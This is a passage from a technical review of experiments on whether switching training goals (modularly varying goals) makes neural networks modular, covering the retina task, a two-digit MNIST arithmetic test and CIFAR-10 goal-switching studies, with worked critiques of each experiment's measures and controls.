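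The team's account of the failure described the 2013 study as an experiment with a fixed goal and a single switch, but Clune and colleagues also evolved populations whose goal switched repeatedly between the same two options. At the best switching rates those populations became modular, as the 2005 populations had. If repeating one switch generally favoured non-modular networks tuned to that switch, neither experiment should have produced modularity. At most, repeated switching favours tuned networks at some switching intervals or under some mutation rules, and modular networks under other conditions.

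The team's alternative explanation was that their algorithm might be unable to find the modular solutions. This is quite plausible, because perfect solutions of any kind are hard to find on this task. Clune and colleagues needed 320 runs for "L and R" and 364 for "L or R" to collect 50 perfect networks without a connection cost, so only about one run in seven succeeded. A somewhat weaker algorithm might rarely find a perfect solution, especially if the goal keeps changing.

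One way to separate the two explanations would be to start with a population of copies of a hand-built modular network and switch the goals as before. If the population stays modular, the original difficulty was in finding the modules. If non-modular networks replace the modular ones and adapt faster at each switch, tuning is the better explanation. The team said they were trying to distinguish the explanations, but they don't appear to have published an answer.

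They did propose avoiding the tuning problem by drawing each new goal at random from a large set, so that the network seldom or never sees the same goal twice (RMVG).

### What switching between AND and OR requires

Working out how much a network has to change at a switch makes the tuning explanation more concrete. Let L be 1 if there is an object on the left and 0 otherwise, and define R the same way for the right. Suppose the output unit receives the sum L + R, adds its bias, and answers yes if the result is positive.

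| Objects in the picture | L + R | Result with bias −1.5 | Result with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1.5 (no) | −0.5 (no) |
| One, on either side | 1 | −0.5 (no) | 0.5 (yes) |
| One on each side | 2 | 0.5 (yes) | 1.5 (yes) |

The unit computes AND with a bias of −1.5 and OR with a bias of −0.5, with no other change needed in the network.

The fast adaptation in the 2013 experiment is consistent with this explanation. In those networks, a unit's output is almost always −1 or 1, biases are whole numbers, and the network's answer is yes if its output is at least 0. An output unit that receives the left and right answers with weights of 1 computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0, so a single mutation can switch it from one to the other. Any given bias moves one step in a given direction with probability 1/48, so about 21 of 1,000 mutated copies would have the right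 change in the first generation. The median of 3 generations suggests that many networks needed a little more than one such mutation, for instance because their bias started at −2.

But the output unit needs only the sum of L and R, which is the number of objects, because AND and OR both treat the two sides alike. A network can compute that sum without a unit for either L or R in its last hidden layer.

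For example, one hidden unit could compute L AND R and another L OR R. Their outputs add up to L + R in every case: 0 + 0 with no object, 0 + 1 with one, and 1 + 1 with two. Alternatively, one hidden unit could compute L + M and the other R − M, where M is any quantity that depends on all eight pixels. M cancels when the output unit adds the two. Both networks mix the two halves of the retina and switch between the goals by changing the same single bias as the modular network.

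This undercuts the argument that a modular network has fewer numbers to adjust. Only one bias has to change in each of the three networks, so selection for fast adaptation to this switch gives the modular network no advantage over the other two. Any network that passes on the right count can match the modular one, without lucky fine-tuning.

The argument has limits. A network that computes L AND R in one unit will often have computed L and R separately in an earlier layer, so it still contains the modules. And a network that uses M must compute M twice and cancel it exactly, which is hard to do with whole-number weights and easily broken by mutation. Modular solutions might therefore be easier to find or to keep, even though they don't adapt any faster. Still, Clune and colleagues found networks that solved the retina task perfectly at every level of modularity they searched, so mixed solutions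 can be found.

A better test would use a different pair of goals, including one such as "L but not R", which is true only if there is an object on the left and none on the right. For this goal, the output unit has to distinguish a lone left object from a lone right one. The network with the units L AND R and L OR R can't do this by changing its output unit, because both pictures produce the same hidden values. The network with L + M and R − M generally can't either, because M no longer cancels when the output unit subtracts R instead of adding it. A network with separate units for L and R can adapt by changing only its output unit. If goals of this kind were among those that alternate, fast adaptation would therefore favour having the two answers available separately.

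### The same switch under gradient descent

The same switch between goals changes a network differently under gradient training than under evolution, because a gradient step changes every weight that affects the error, while a mutation can change a single bias and nothing else.

Start with a simplified case in which the units for L and R are already perfect and only the output unit learns. Its output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1, with

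z = w₁L + w₂R + b

and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for yes-or-no tasks. Let the weights be 10 and the bias −15, so that the unit computes AND, and suppose that a quarter of the pictures have an object only on the left and another quarter only on the right. When the goal becomes OR, those pictures are the ones the network gets wrong. All of them push the bias up, but only half of them push up each weight, because w₁ has no effect on a picture without a left object. The bias therefore rises about twice as fast as each weight.

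With a step size of 0.1, the network takes about 80 steps to start giving the right answer for pictures with one object. By then the bias has risen from −15 to about −11.7, and both weights from 10 to about 11.7. Gradient descent changes the weights as well as the bias, although changing the bias alone would have been enough.

The timescale of 80 steps is rough, since the exact number depends on the weights and the step size. If the goals switch much faster than this, z stays near 0 for pictures with one object and the output stays near one half, as it would under joint training. The intervals would have to be longer for the network to adapt to each goal in turn.

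Suppose the units for L and R learn as well. After the switch to OR, the output is too low for a picture with only a right object, and gradient descent changes every weight that can raise it. These include the weights of the unit for L, which shift towards making it respond to a picture with no left object. The switch therefore makes the network worse at detecting left objects, even though that subgoal hasn't changed.

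This push is weaker the closer the unit's output already is to 0 or 1. Suppose the unit has the same S-shaped activation function as the output unit, and its output for the picture is h. The push on its summed input is then 10h(1 − h) times the push on the output unit's bias. For h = 0.1 this factor is 0.9, so the unit for L changes nearly as readily as the bias that ought to change. For h = 0.01 the factor is 0.1. Units with outputs near 0 or 1 therefore mostly stay the same across a switch, while units with intermediate outputs, which are common early in training, get overwritten. A higher learning rate for the output unit would help to protect them, much as fast gates protected the weight matrices in the linear networks that alternated between conflicting tasks.

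However, protecting the units for L and R doesn't create them. Without competitors, a network gains nothing directly from adapting quickly. It may still drift, as Kashtan and Alon suggested, to where good solutions to both goals lie close together. But on the retina task this doesn't favor modular networks, because the solutions for AND and OR differ by one bias in the mixed networks too.

Gradient descent might still separate the two sides for some other reason. For example, L depends only on the left pixels, so a unit that mixes in the right pixels carries variation that other units have to cancel. But the same would be true under joint training, where the network learns the object count directly. If switching did produce modules on this task, the first comparison would be with a joint-training run.

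Nobody appears to have published a run of the retina task that combines backpropagation with switching goals. The literature on the task comes from research on simulated evolution. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists five earlier studies that used it, from 2005 to 2014. All five used evolved networks, as did the 2019 study. The 2022 team later used simple networks and the retina task to test whether modular solutions tolerate small changes in their weights better than non-modular ones. They said that they seemed to, but didn't describe switching goals in those experiments.

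The missing experiment would be small because the task and the networks are small. The team's proposal for gradient descent used a different task, in which a network reads two handwritten digits and does arithmetic on them while the formula keeps changing.

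## Two-digit arithmetic with randomly changing goals

To keep networks from becoming tuned to one repeated switch between goals, the 2022 team used randomly sampled MVG (RMVG), drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals with the same subgoals. Only the subgoals carry over from one goal to the next. If modules help with changes that are new to the network, as the team argued, RMVG should favour modules more than alternation does.

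In June 2022 Callum McDougall's team described ten experiments for readers to run, one of which was a test of this idea for gradient descent. One reader ran a small version and posted the results in reply. The experiment directly tests MVG with gradient training, though its task is very different from the original ones.

### The proposed test

The network's input is two handwritten digits, x and y, from MNIST, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. The network must output ax + by, where a and b are numbers that change after a fixed number of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It never receives a and b as inputs, so it can adapt to them only through the loss. The two subgoals are reading the left digit and reading the right one, and only the final arithmetic varies. A modular network would have two separate digit readers and a last step that combines their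 answers.

The team suggested a convolutional network, which sweeps small filters across the picture, and a modularity score Q calculated from the sizes of the filters' weights. These choices don't fit together well because the same filters pass over both digits, so the natural solution is one digit reader that the network uses twice. If each filter counts as one node, the left and right readers are the same nodes and can't be placed in different groups when calculating Q.

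The team also asked whether the choice of optimiser would matter, for example using plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It might, because rotating the hidden layer changes Adam's step sizes, so the rotation argument against modular wiring in two-layer linear networks doesn't cover Adam.

### What the reader did

The reader joined two digits side by side into a single image and trained a network with only two units in its second-to-last layer, so all information about the image reaches the output as two numbers. The loss was squared error.

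One group of networks trained on x + y for 100 epochs. For the other group, the reader drew new values of a and b from the nonzero integers between −8 and 8 every 10 epochs, except in the last 10 epochs, when a and b were both 1. Both groups therefore finished on the same goal, so the final goal could not explain any difference between them.

Each varying run went through nine goals drawn at random from 256 possible pairs. The chance that the same pair came up twice in a run is about 13 per cent, so most runs never repeated a goal.

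To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit, replaced the other with a random one, and recorded how much the activations (the units' outputs) changed. If v and w are the lists of activations before and after, the score is

|v − w| / √(|v||w|)

where |·| is the length of a list treated as a vector. In a modular network, replacing the left digit should leave the right digit's reader alone, so a lower score is meant to indicate more modularity.

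The score averaged 0.68 ± 0.02 over four runs with the fixed goal and 0.55 ± 0.05 over about four runs with varying goals, a fall of roughly 20 per cent. The 0.55 excludes one or two runs in which the network failed to predict anything. The reader concluded that varying the goals has some effect, but was unhappy with the score and called measurement the hard part.

The difference is probably not due to chance, though its meaning is much less clear. If the ± figures are standard deviations over four runs each, the gap is nearly five standard errors.

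### What the score measures

Suppose all the change happens in units that carry a share p of the squared length of v. Suppose also that their old and new activations have the same length and a cosine of c, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With the total length set to 1, the squared distance between v and w is p + p − 2pc, so the score equals

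√(2p(1 − c))

Squaring the two results gives 0.46 and 0.30, so p(1 − c) fell by about 35 per cent. If c stayed the same, then p, the share of the activity that a new digit disturbs, fell by the same proportion, which is roughly what the reader hoped to detect. But p may not have changed. In a network with two equal and completely separate halves, p is 0.5, and the scores would fit a rise in c from 0.54 to 0.70. In a network where every unit responds to both digits, p is 1, and the scores would fit a rise in c from 0.77 to 0.85. A completely mixed network can therefore score 0.55 while a completely separate one scores 0.68.

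It is easy to change c without changing anything that matters. Take just the two units before the output, and replace the left digit 2 with a 7 while the right digit stays at 4:

| What the two units hold | Activations before | Activations after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | (2, 4) | (7, 4) | 0.83 |
| x + 10 and y + 10 | (12, 14) | (17, 14) | 0.25 |
| x + y and x − y + 9 | (6, 7) | (11, 12) | 0.58 |

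The first two networks keep the digits equally separate. The second differs only in having larger biases, which the output unit can cancel with its own bias. Yet its score is less than a third of the first network's. The third network mixes the digits in both units and still scores lower than the first. The reader's score covered more of the network than these two units, but biases can distort it in the same way in any layer.

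A network that ignores the picture scores 0, the best possible result. The reader excluded the runs that failed completely, but a network that had only partly learned the task might also respond weakly to a new digit. The reader did not report final errors, so poorer learning could explain some of the drop.

The architecture can also affect the separation. In the early layers of a convolutional network, each activation depends on a small patch of the picture, so most activations on the right stay the same when the left digit changes, however the network was trained. The reader didn't describe the layers before the last two. If they were convolutional, both groups had some of the separation from the start.

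### What random goals require of the network

The task has a difficulty that even a perfect score would not remove. For a fixed goal of x + y, one unit can hold the sum and the other can do nothing. But if the network must adapt between two goals that aren't multiples of each other by changing only its output weights, the two units must together hold enough information to recover both x and y. Two random pairs from the reader's set are multiples of each other only about 2 per cent of the time, so the varying runs almost always involved goals that required both numbers.

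But the digits need not be in separate units. If the units hold x + y and x − y, output weights of (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2 give

(a + b)/2 · (x + y) + (a − b)/2 · (x − y) = ax + by

for every a and b. More generally, the units can hold any mixture that the output layer can undo. A constant offset, like the 9 in the table, keeps the activations positive, so units that can't output negative numbers can hold such mixtures as well.

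The mixed network doesn't adapt more slowly, either. It has the same two output weights to change. Since x and y vary independently and by the same amount, x + y and x − y are also uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts. Gradient descent on the output layer therefore learns a new goal at the same rate from either pair, once the units are on the same scale and have an average of zero. Strongly correlated units, such as x and x + 0.1y, would slow it down. Fast adaptation thus favours two uncorrelated units, which any rotation of x and y provides.

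This weakens the case for RMVG on this task. Random goals prevent a network from becoming tuned to one switch, but it can still become tuned to the whole family of goals. A mixed network can do that as well as a modular one. The "count" networks on the retina task avoided the pressure to form modules in a similar way.

Goals with a varying nonlinear step might be more informative. For example, the target could be f(x) + g(y), with f and g redrawn from a large set of curves. A network with a separate unit for x could adapt to a new f by changing only the weights that follow that unit. A network that represented x + y and x − y would have to recover x before applying f, and so would also contain a separate signal for x.

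### The effect of the goals' size and average

The range from −8 to 8 makes some results hard to interpret. Because positive and negative values are equally likely, a and b both average zero. Very fast switching, like joint training with one output, would teach the network to output zero whatever the digits are, so this kind of joint training can't serve as a control.

The reader's intervals were much too long for that. With 60,000 pairs per epoch in batches of 64, ten epochs come to about 9,400 steps, which is plenty of time to learn each goal. But anyone who repeated the experiment with much shorter intervals could get a network that had learned nothing and mistake it for evidence against MVG.

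Drawing a and b from 1 to 8 would avoid this. Their average would be 4.5, so joint training would teach the network 4.5(x + y). That is the fixed goal with a larger output, so a fixed-goal run could also serve as the joint-training run.

The size of a and b may also explain the failed runs. If all ten digits are equally common and a network has learned one random goal perfectly when the next one arrives, its squared error just after the switch is about 2,900 on average. A network that starts at zero and trains on x + y has an initial squared error of about 98. With plain gradient descent, a step size that works well for the fixed goal could be far too large after a switch.

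If the units output zero whenever their summed input is negative, as the most common type does, one oversized step can switch a unit off for every picture. The unit then passes back no gradient and may never recover. If both units are off, the network outputs the same number for every picture. If only one is off, the other can still hold x + y, which is enough to solve the final goal, so the run would look like a success even though the network could no longer recover both digits. This explanation is a guess, because the reader didn't investigate the cause of the failures, but checking for inactive units would be easy.

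### Missing comparisons

The two groups differ in several ways unrelated to shared subgoals. The varying networks trained on x + y for only 10 epochs, compared with 100 for the others, and most of the targets they trained on were much larger. A third group could train for 90 epochs on one random goal, such as 5x − 3y, and then for the last 10 on x + y. If these networks also scored about 0.55, repeated switching would not be needed to explain the drop.

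A network with two outputs, x + y and x − y, would replace the unusable joint-training run. It would have to keep both digits recoverable, but its goals would never switch. If it scored about the same as the networks trained on varying goals, the drop would probably come from having to preserve both digits.

Unrelated goals are harder to find for this task because every calculation with the two digits requires reading them. The goals would have to concern other properties of the picture, such as the digits' slant or stroke thickness.

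The score also needs to be calibrated, for example on networks built so that their separation is known in advance, like those in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. Each of those networks has two densely connected halves that receive one MNIST digit each, and the wiring between the halves ranges across networks from a single connection in each direction to full connectivity. Scoring such networks would show whether a drop from 0.68 to 0.55 corresponds to a real change in separation.

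Measuring modularity at the end of the last 10 epochs creates another problem. The final goal needs only the sum of the digits, and in the 2009 linear model, modules faded once the goal stopped changing. The reader's networks might therefore have been more modular before those epochs than after them. Comparing scores from both times would show whether they were.

The experiment is decent evidence that training with varying goals leaves a network in a different state from training on x + y alone, but very weak evidence that it makes the network more modular. Larger biases or poorer learning can affect the score in the same way as separation, and the task doesn't favor keeping the digits separate over mixing them.

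The experiment doesn't seem to have led to a larger one. LessWrong's index of posts on modularity, *Modularity*, runs to mid-2025, and no post title in it mentions a repeat of the two-digit test. The index covers only one website, so similar experiments may exist elsewhere under other names.

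## Switching image-classification goals in convolutional networks

Two years before the two-digit experiment, Lu Chen and Masayuki Murata used photographs to test goal switching under gradient descent. They trained a convolutional network to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows an airplane, and kept changing the question. A network that learns a new skill usually loses the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and they hoped modules would keep the skills apart.

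The conference paper *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals* (2020) mainly measures how fast a network relearns a goal. The journal paper *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020) also calculates Q. Both papers thank Kashtan for his source code, but neither reports running the original logic or retina task.

### The goals and the network

The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. When the goal changes from "airplane?" to "truck?", the correct answers change but the pictures stay the same, and nothing in the input indicates the current goal.

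Whether this counts as MVG is debatable. Chen and Murata concede in the conference paper that their goals share no clear subproblems, and they use a different name for the method there, though they call it MVG in the journal paper. The goals instead share image features such as edges and curves, so no module could match a subgoal as a left-side detector does in the retina task, and the experiments can test only for structural modularity. Chen and Murata also did not run the method with unrelated goals, such as randomly assigned labels.

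The goals conflict less than AND and OR do. The answer to both "airplane?" and "truck?" is no for 80 per cent of the pictures, and the answers differ only for airplanes and trucks. A network that always outputs no is right 90 per cent of the time, so the baseline for accuracies in these experiments is 0.90. Chen and Murata weighted the yes and no answers to balance them, so that the rare yes answers would count.

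That weighting changes what a network would learn from joint training. If a yes counts nine times as much as a no, the best compromise for a picture of an airplane or a truck is an output of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. A network with one yes-or-no output would therefore learn the fixed goal "airplane or truck?". A better joint-training run would have a separate output for each class, which is close to the ten-way classification that CIFAR-10 was made for. Neither paper includes such a run.

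The network comes from an example in the documentation of Keras, a software library. It has four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and two outputs. It was trained by gradient descent without momentum. In the journal paper, each batch held 32 pictures, so one epoch is about 1,560 steps.

In the journal paper, the goal switched every epoch. At each switch, the program multiplied every filter weight by 0.99, a form of weight decay that the fixed-goal run didn't have. Chen and Murata added this shrinkage because some reduction of connection cost seemed necessary to prevent forgetting, and they point out that the 2005 algorithm penalised networks above a certain size.

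### The modularity scores

Each convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, which are filtered versions of the picture. A three-by-three filter links each channel to every channel in the next layer. Chen and Murata turned this into a graph with the channels as nodes (3 for the picture's colours, then 32, 32, 64 and 64). The strength of a link is the variance of the nine numbers in its filter, multiplied by the total number of channels in the two layers to compensate for the smaller starting weights in larger layers. They then used the Louvain method, a standard search algorithm, to search for the grouping with the highest Q.

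The graph leaves out the fully connected layers, which hold about 95 per cent of the network's weights. This omission is a problem because these layers turn image features into an answer, so one would expect the computations for "airplane?" and "truck?" to be separated there. Even a clean split among the 512 fully connected units would leave Q unchanged.

The main scores, together with two from a later part of the paper, are as follows.

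| Training | Learning rate | 0.99 shrinkage | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of 10 networks) | – | – | 0.1424 ± 0.0018 |
| Airplane only | 0.07 | No | 0.1865 |
| Truck for 100 epochs, then airplane for 600 | Not stated | No | 0.1933 |
| Airplane only, cost-only control | Not stated | Yes | 0.1995 |
| Airplane and truck, switching every epoch | 0.1 | Yes | 0.2041 |
| One class only | 0.01 | No | 0.2339 |
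| One class only, every filter shrunk | 0.01 | Yes | 0.2694 |

Every score for a trained network comes from a single run. Only the score for untrained networks is an average.

Switching gave a Q 0.0176 higher than the fixed goal did, and Q also rose with two other sets of goals. When Chen and Murata alternated between "bird?" and "dog?", Q was 0.2203, against 0.1856 for bird alone. With the 20 broad classes of the related CIFAR-100 dataset, it was 0.2193 for switching and 0.1982 for a fixed goal. Three comparisons in the same direction make it fairly likely that the whole procedure raises Q a little. But the procedure combines switching with shrinkage and a higher learning rate, so the increase may not be due to switching alone.

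### What the cost-only run settles

The cost-only control kept the shrinkage but removed the switching. It scored 0.1995, 0.0130 above the fixed-goal run, so shrinkage alone produced about three quarters of the increase. Switching accounts for at most the remaining 0.0046 in this comparison.

That remainder is too small to interpret from one network per condition. The network that learned trucks first and airplanes afterwards had no shrinkage and only one change of goal, yet it scored 0.0068 higher than the network that learned only airplanes. Chen and Murata describe those two scores as close, and the scores of the switching run and the cost-only run differ by even less.

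They nevertheless conclude that restricting the links can't reproduce the result of switching. This may be right for the speed of learning, which they also compared, but the control is evidence against it for modularity, because most of the rise in modularity doesn't need switching.

Shrinkage affects Q only in combination with training, because Q depends on the relative strengths of the links, and multiplying all the filters by 0.99 leaves those unchanged. A weight that training doesn't renew halves in about 69 epochs and falls to 0.24 per cent of its original value after 600. The random starting weights, which link every channel to every channel of the next layer, therefore fade unless the network uses them. This probably explains the gain in the cost-only run, though nobody checked.

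However, the gain from shrinkage alone on one goal is a poor guide to the gain on another. In the second half of the journal paper, Chen and Murata trained on single goals at a learning rate of 0.01, and one of their conditions again shrank every filter by a factor of 0.99 each epoch. This raised Q from 0.2339 to 0.2694 in the first example but barely changed it in the second, where the goal was "dog?" (0.2336 to 0.2343). The paper doesn't report Q for shrinkage alone on the bird and dog pair or on CIFAR-100.

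Lowering the learning rate from 0.07 to 0.01 raised the fixed-goal network's Q by 0.047, nearly three times the difference between switching and the fixed goal. At 0.01, the fixed-goal network scored 0.2339, compared with 0.2041 for the switching network. On CIFAR-100, too, the fixed-goal run at the lower rate scored higher (0.2563) than the switching run (0.2193).

If lower learning rates generally give higher scores, the switching network was at a disadvantage, because it trained at 0.1 and the fixed-goal network at 0.07. A comparison at matched rates might therefore show a larger effect of switching. Chen and Murata lowered the rate for the fixed goal because training at 0.1 became unstable. They could also have run the switching condition at 0.01, but the paper reports no score for switching at that rate.

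Comparing switching runs with each other gives better evidence that the goals have an effect. Chen and Murata switched among 2, 4, 6 or 8 goals, and Q tended to rise with the number. Shrinkage doesn't explain this trend if all these networks shrank by the same factor. But the trend links modularity only to the number of goals, and it might also appear in networks trained on all their goals at once. The choice of goals matters too, since Q was 0.016 higher for the bird and dog network than for the airplane and truck network, although each had two goals.

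### Learning classes the network has never been asked about

Chen and Murata also tested whether switching prepares a network for new goals. They trained each of the already trained networks for another 50 epochs on "cat?" or "ship?", neither of which had been a goal before. The network that had switched between airplane and truck learned both faster than the one trained only on airplanes. The lead was larger for cats, which they attribute to ships being more like airplanes than cats are. The bird and dog network had a clear lead on ships.

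The cost-only network learned the new classes more slowly than the switching network, so in these runs shrinkage did not fully explain the switching network's faster learning. Training on a second goal once did not fully explain it either, since the network that learned trucks and then airplanes was about as slow on cats as the one that learned only airplanes.

Every switching network learned to recognize cats faster than the fixed-goal network did, but those that alternated airplane with deer, dog or horse were slower than the fixed-goal network to learn ships. Learning generally got faster as the number of goals rose from two to eight, while accuracy on the trained goals fell. These results again come from single networks and were published as curves.

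Shared features can explain most of this without modules. A network that must recognise eight of the ten classes has to keep features that work for all eight, and some of these will also work for a ninth. Training on the same eight classes together would also build those features, perhaps more effectively.

The second half of the journal paper has a useful test of whether modularity is what speeds up learning. Chen and Murata kept the goal fixed and applied the 0.99 shrinkage only to filters that ran between groups, finding the groups afresh every ten epochs. This forces Q up. Their best version reached 0.5506, with 15 groups, and learned new classes faster than the fixed-goal network did. But it learned them more slowly than the switching network, whose Q was only 0.2041. They consider the difference inevitable, since the forced network had trained on one goal. That seems a fair explanation,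 and it means that experience with several goals did more for learning speed than a much higher Q. (The learning rates differed here as well.)

Another control suggests that the speed comparisons are noisy. In each epoch it multiplied a new random 90 per cent of the filters by 0.99, so the average factor was 0.991, almost the same as when every filter was multiplied by 0.99. Yet the randomly shrunk network behaved like the fixed-goal network, while the fully shrunk one learned new classes faster. Either chance differences between runs are as large as the effect, or the two procedures differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

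To explain the switching network's speed, Chen and Murata compared its filter weights before and after it learned a new class. The two sets of weights were more strongly correlated for filters within groups than for filters between groups. They take this as a sign that the network preserves its modules and adapts the links between them, as the theory of modularly varying goals suggests it would.

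But the correlation would differ even if learning changed all filters equally, because the grouping tends to place filters with large variance inside groups. Suppose learning adds a random change of the same typical size to every weight. The correlation between the weights before and after is then 2/√5 = 0.89 for a set whose standard deviation is twice that of the changes, and 1/√2 = 0.71 for a set whose standard deviation equals that of the changes. The same arithmetic may explain why the weights as a whole changed most in the cost-only network and least in the fixed-goal network, whose weights had never shrunk.

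### Switching intervals and relearning

The conference paper reports no Q scores but, unlike the other paper, it tests different switching intervals. Chen and Murata describe no shrinkage in the conference paper. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for switching goals and 0.01 for the fixed goal.

They first alternated the goals "airplane?" and "ship?" for 600 epochs, switching every 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 epochs. They then trained each network on "airplane?" again and tracked how fast its accuracy rose. The networks that had switched goals reached 0.965 accuracy within a few epochs. Networks trained on one goal throughout ended with higher accuracy on that goal, above 0.98 for both airplanes and ships.

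For comparison, Chen and Murata trained a network only on ships and then gave it the airplane goal. They treat this network as having completely forgotten airplanes, although it had never learned them. The test compares relearning with learning for the first time, so a network that had forgotten most, but not all, of what it knew about airplanes would still outperform the ships-only network. A fairer comparison would be a network that learned airplanes, then ships, and then airplanes again.

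With more goals, the results depended on the interval. Chen and Murata tried 2 to 10 goals with intervals of 1, 10, 20 and 100 epochs. At an interval of 1, every switching network relearned airplanes faster than the ship network learned them, and networks with fewer goals relearned fastest. This advantage shrank as the interval grew. At an interval of 100, training with more than six goals slowed relearning. They recommend short intervals for many goals and longer ones for few goals, since longer intervals gave better accuracy on the trained goals.

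The design ties the interval to something else, though: how often airplanes came up, and how recently. Training continued until a full round of goals ended at or after epoch 600. If the goals followed the order in which the paper lists them, with airplane first, the schedules worked out like this:

| Number of goals | Interval (epochs) | Times airplane was the goal | Epochs since airplane was last the goal |
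|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 400 |
| 7 | 100 | 1 | 600 |
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 900 |

With seven or more goals and an interval of 100 epochs, the network learned airplanes once, at the start, and then trained on other classes for at least 600 epochs. No goal returned before the test. This is ordinary training on one task after another, and one would expect it to lead to slow relearning. The result therefore doesn't show that long intervals make MVG fail, because MVG needs goals that come back, or at least new goals that reuse the same parts.

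The amount of practice doesn't explain the slowdown. With ten goals, the network at interval 100 had trained on airplanes for 100 epochs in total, while the one at interval 1 had trained on them for only 60 and relearned faster. How recently and how often the goal returned evidently mattered more. Separating these two factors from the interval itself would require training for many more rounds and testing each network after the same delay.

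### Motif counts

Instead of Q, the conference paper reports counts of network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often than chance would predict. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon had found that MVG produced motifs as well as modules. Chen and Murata looked at two four-node patterns, the bifan and the diamond. In a bifan, two channels each feed the same two channels in the next layer. In a diamond, one channel feeds two others, which both feed a fourth.

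A trained convolutional network has a link between every pair of channels in neighbouring layers, so Chen and Murata first removed the weakest links. They ranked the filters in each layer by variance and cut those below a chosen percentile. Then they counted the patterns and subtracted the average count found in 10 networks with random weights that had been cut in the same way.

The switching networks had more bifans and diamonds than the random ones, and fewer copies of these patterns with one link missing. The difference was clearest with 20 per cent of the filters removed. Fixed-goal networks showed the same tendency more weakly. Chen and Murata infer that the switching networks were more modular.

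That inference is weak, because a bifan can form without any division into groups. If two large layers keep a random 80 per cent of the links between them, the chance that two given channels in the first both connect to two given channels in the second is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If each layer is instead divided into halves, with all the links kept between matching halves and a random 60 per cent kept across them, the network is modular but the average chance is still 0.41. If a fifth of the channels in the first layer lose all their links and the others keep all of theirs, the average chance rises to 0.64, although the network has no groups.

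So an excess of bifans is better evidence that some channels have become much more important than others. This could easily happen at a learning rate of 0.1, where channels may stop responding altogether. The fixed-goal networks trained at a rate of 0.01. Comparing the networks with randomised ones that keep each channel's number of links, as Kashtan and Alon did, would remove much of this problem.

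### Reinforcement learning and later experiments

Chen later extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In the final report on the grant behind this work, *Designing Neural Network for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting Inspired by Brain Modularity*, she states that agents trained repeatedly on different environments lost less accuracy in an unfamiliar environment than agents trained only on their immediate one. The report gives no modularity result for these agents, and varied training can improve generalisation without modules.

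The experiments are probably those in Chen and Murata (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in C-RAN for Dynamic Environment*. C-RAN, which is among the grant's keywords, is a design for mobile phone networks in which base stations share central computers. Conditions in these environments vary over time or from place to place. Whether the environments also share subgoals in the 2005 sense would depend on how one divides the task.

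Few later studies of feedforward networks switch goals. The nearest is Sandbrink and colleagues' work on gated networks, which includes a small test with images. They trained a convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits, then replaced its last stage with two weight matrices and two gates. One task was to give each digit its usual label, and the other used a fixed rearrangement of the ten labels. The tasks alternated in blocks, and the network was not told which task applied.

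The shared part is much clearer in this test than in Chen and Murata's experiments, because both tasks require recognising the digit and differ only in the label they assign to it. Over ten seeds, the network with fast, regularised gates recovered its accuracy quickly after the first few switches, and each gate came to respond to one task. The comparison network, without those constraints, had to relearn the labels after every switch. Both networks were trained with the same switching, so switching alone did not produce the fast recovery. The two separate paths were also built in, so the test shows how a network can learn to use modules it is given, but not that a uniform network develops them.

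*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) also starts with existing modules. It compares a modular network with an undivided one on task A, then task B, then A again. Interference between the tasks stayed low in the modular network but was considerably larger in the undivided one, especially for similar tasks and small starting weights. This supports Chen and Murata's idea that modules can reduce forgetting. Testing their other idea, that changing the goals creates the modules, requires a network that starts without them.

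In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a fully connected network on five calculations at once, such as a + b and ab, rather than switching between goals. Each calculation had its own set of outputs. They scored how far each important weight served one calculation rather than several, with higher scores meaning more specialisation. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score over 30 runs was 0.277 without a penalty on the size of the weights and 0.883 with a fairly strong one.

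One of their task families uses pairs of handwritten digits as input, so it comes close to the joint-training run that the two-digit experiment lacked, but they looked for specialisation by calculation rather than by digit. Their set-up could also test MVG directly, by training the same network on the five calculations in turn, with the same penalty and total number of steps, and comparing its specialisation with that of the jointly trained network.

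## Recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared parts

Neuroscientists often train one recurrent network on many tasks that share parts, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. But no published experiment appears to switch a recurrent network between combinations of shared subgoals without giving it a signal for the current goal. One may exist under another name, for example in neuroscience or robotics. The existing experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about MVG. Most give the network a signal for the current task or start with modules already in place.

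### How a recurrent network learns

A recurrent network works through a sequence in time steps. At each step, its units receive their own previous outputs as well as the new input. If r_t is the list of the units' outputs at step t and u_t is the input, then

r_t = f(W r_{t−1} + U u_t + b)

where W holds the weights between the units, U the weights from the inputs, b the biases, and f is the activation function. The network can hold on to information after the input that carried it has gone. A subgoal can therefore be a stage of the task, such as remembering a direction, and not just a part of the input, such as the left half of a picture.

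Backpropagation through time treats a recurrent network as a feedforward network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. It runs the sequence forwards, passes the error back through all the steps, and adds up each weight's gradients across the steps. It then takes an ordinary gradient step.

Recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. If a single unit starts at 1 and multiplies its output by w at every step, its output after 50 steps is w⁵⁰, and each of the 50 uses of the weight contributes w⁴⁹ to the slope. That contribution is about 0.006 if w is 0.9 and about 107 if w is 1.1. Because slopes can shrink or grow this much, some recurrent networks never learn their tasks.

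### What a task cue changes

Most of these experiments use a task cue, which is a set of extra inputs, one per task. The input for the current task is 1 and the others are 0. During task k, the cue adds the same list of numbers c_k to the units' summed inputs at every step:

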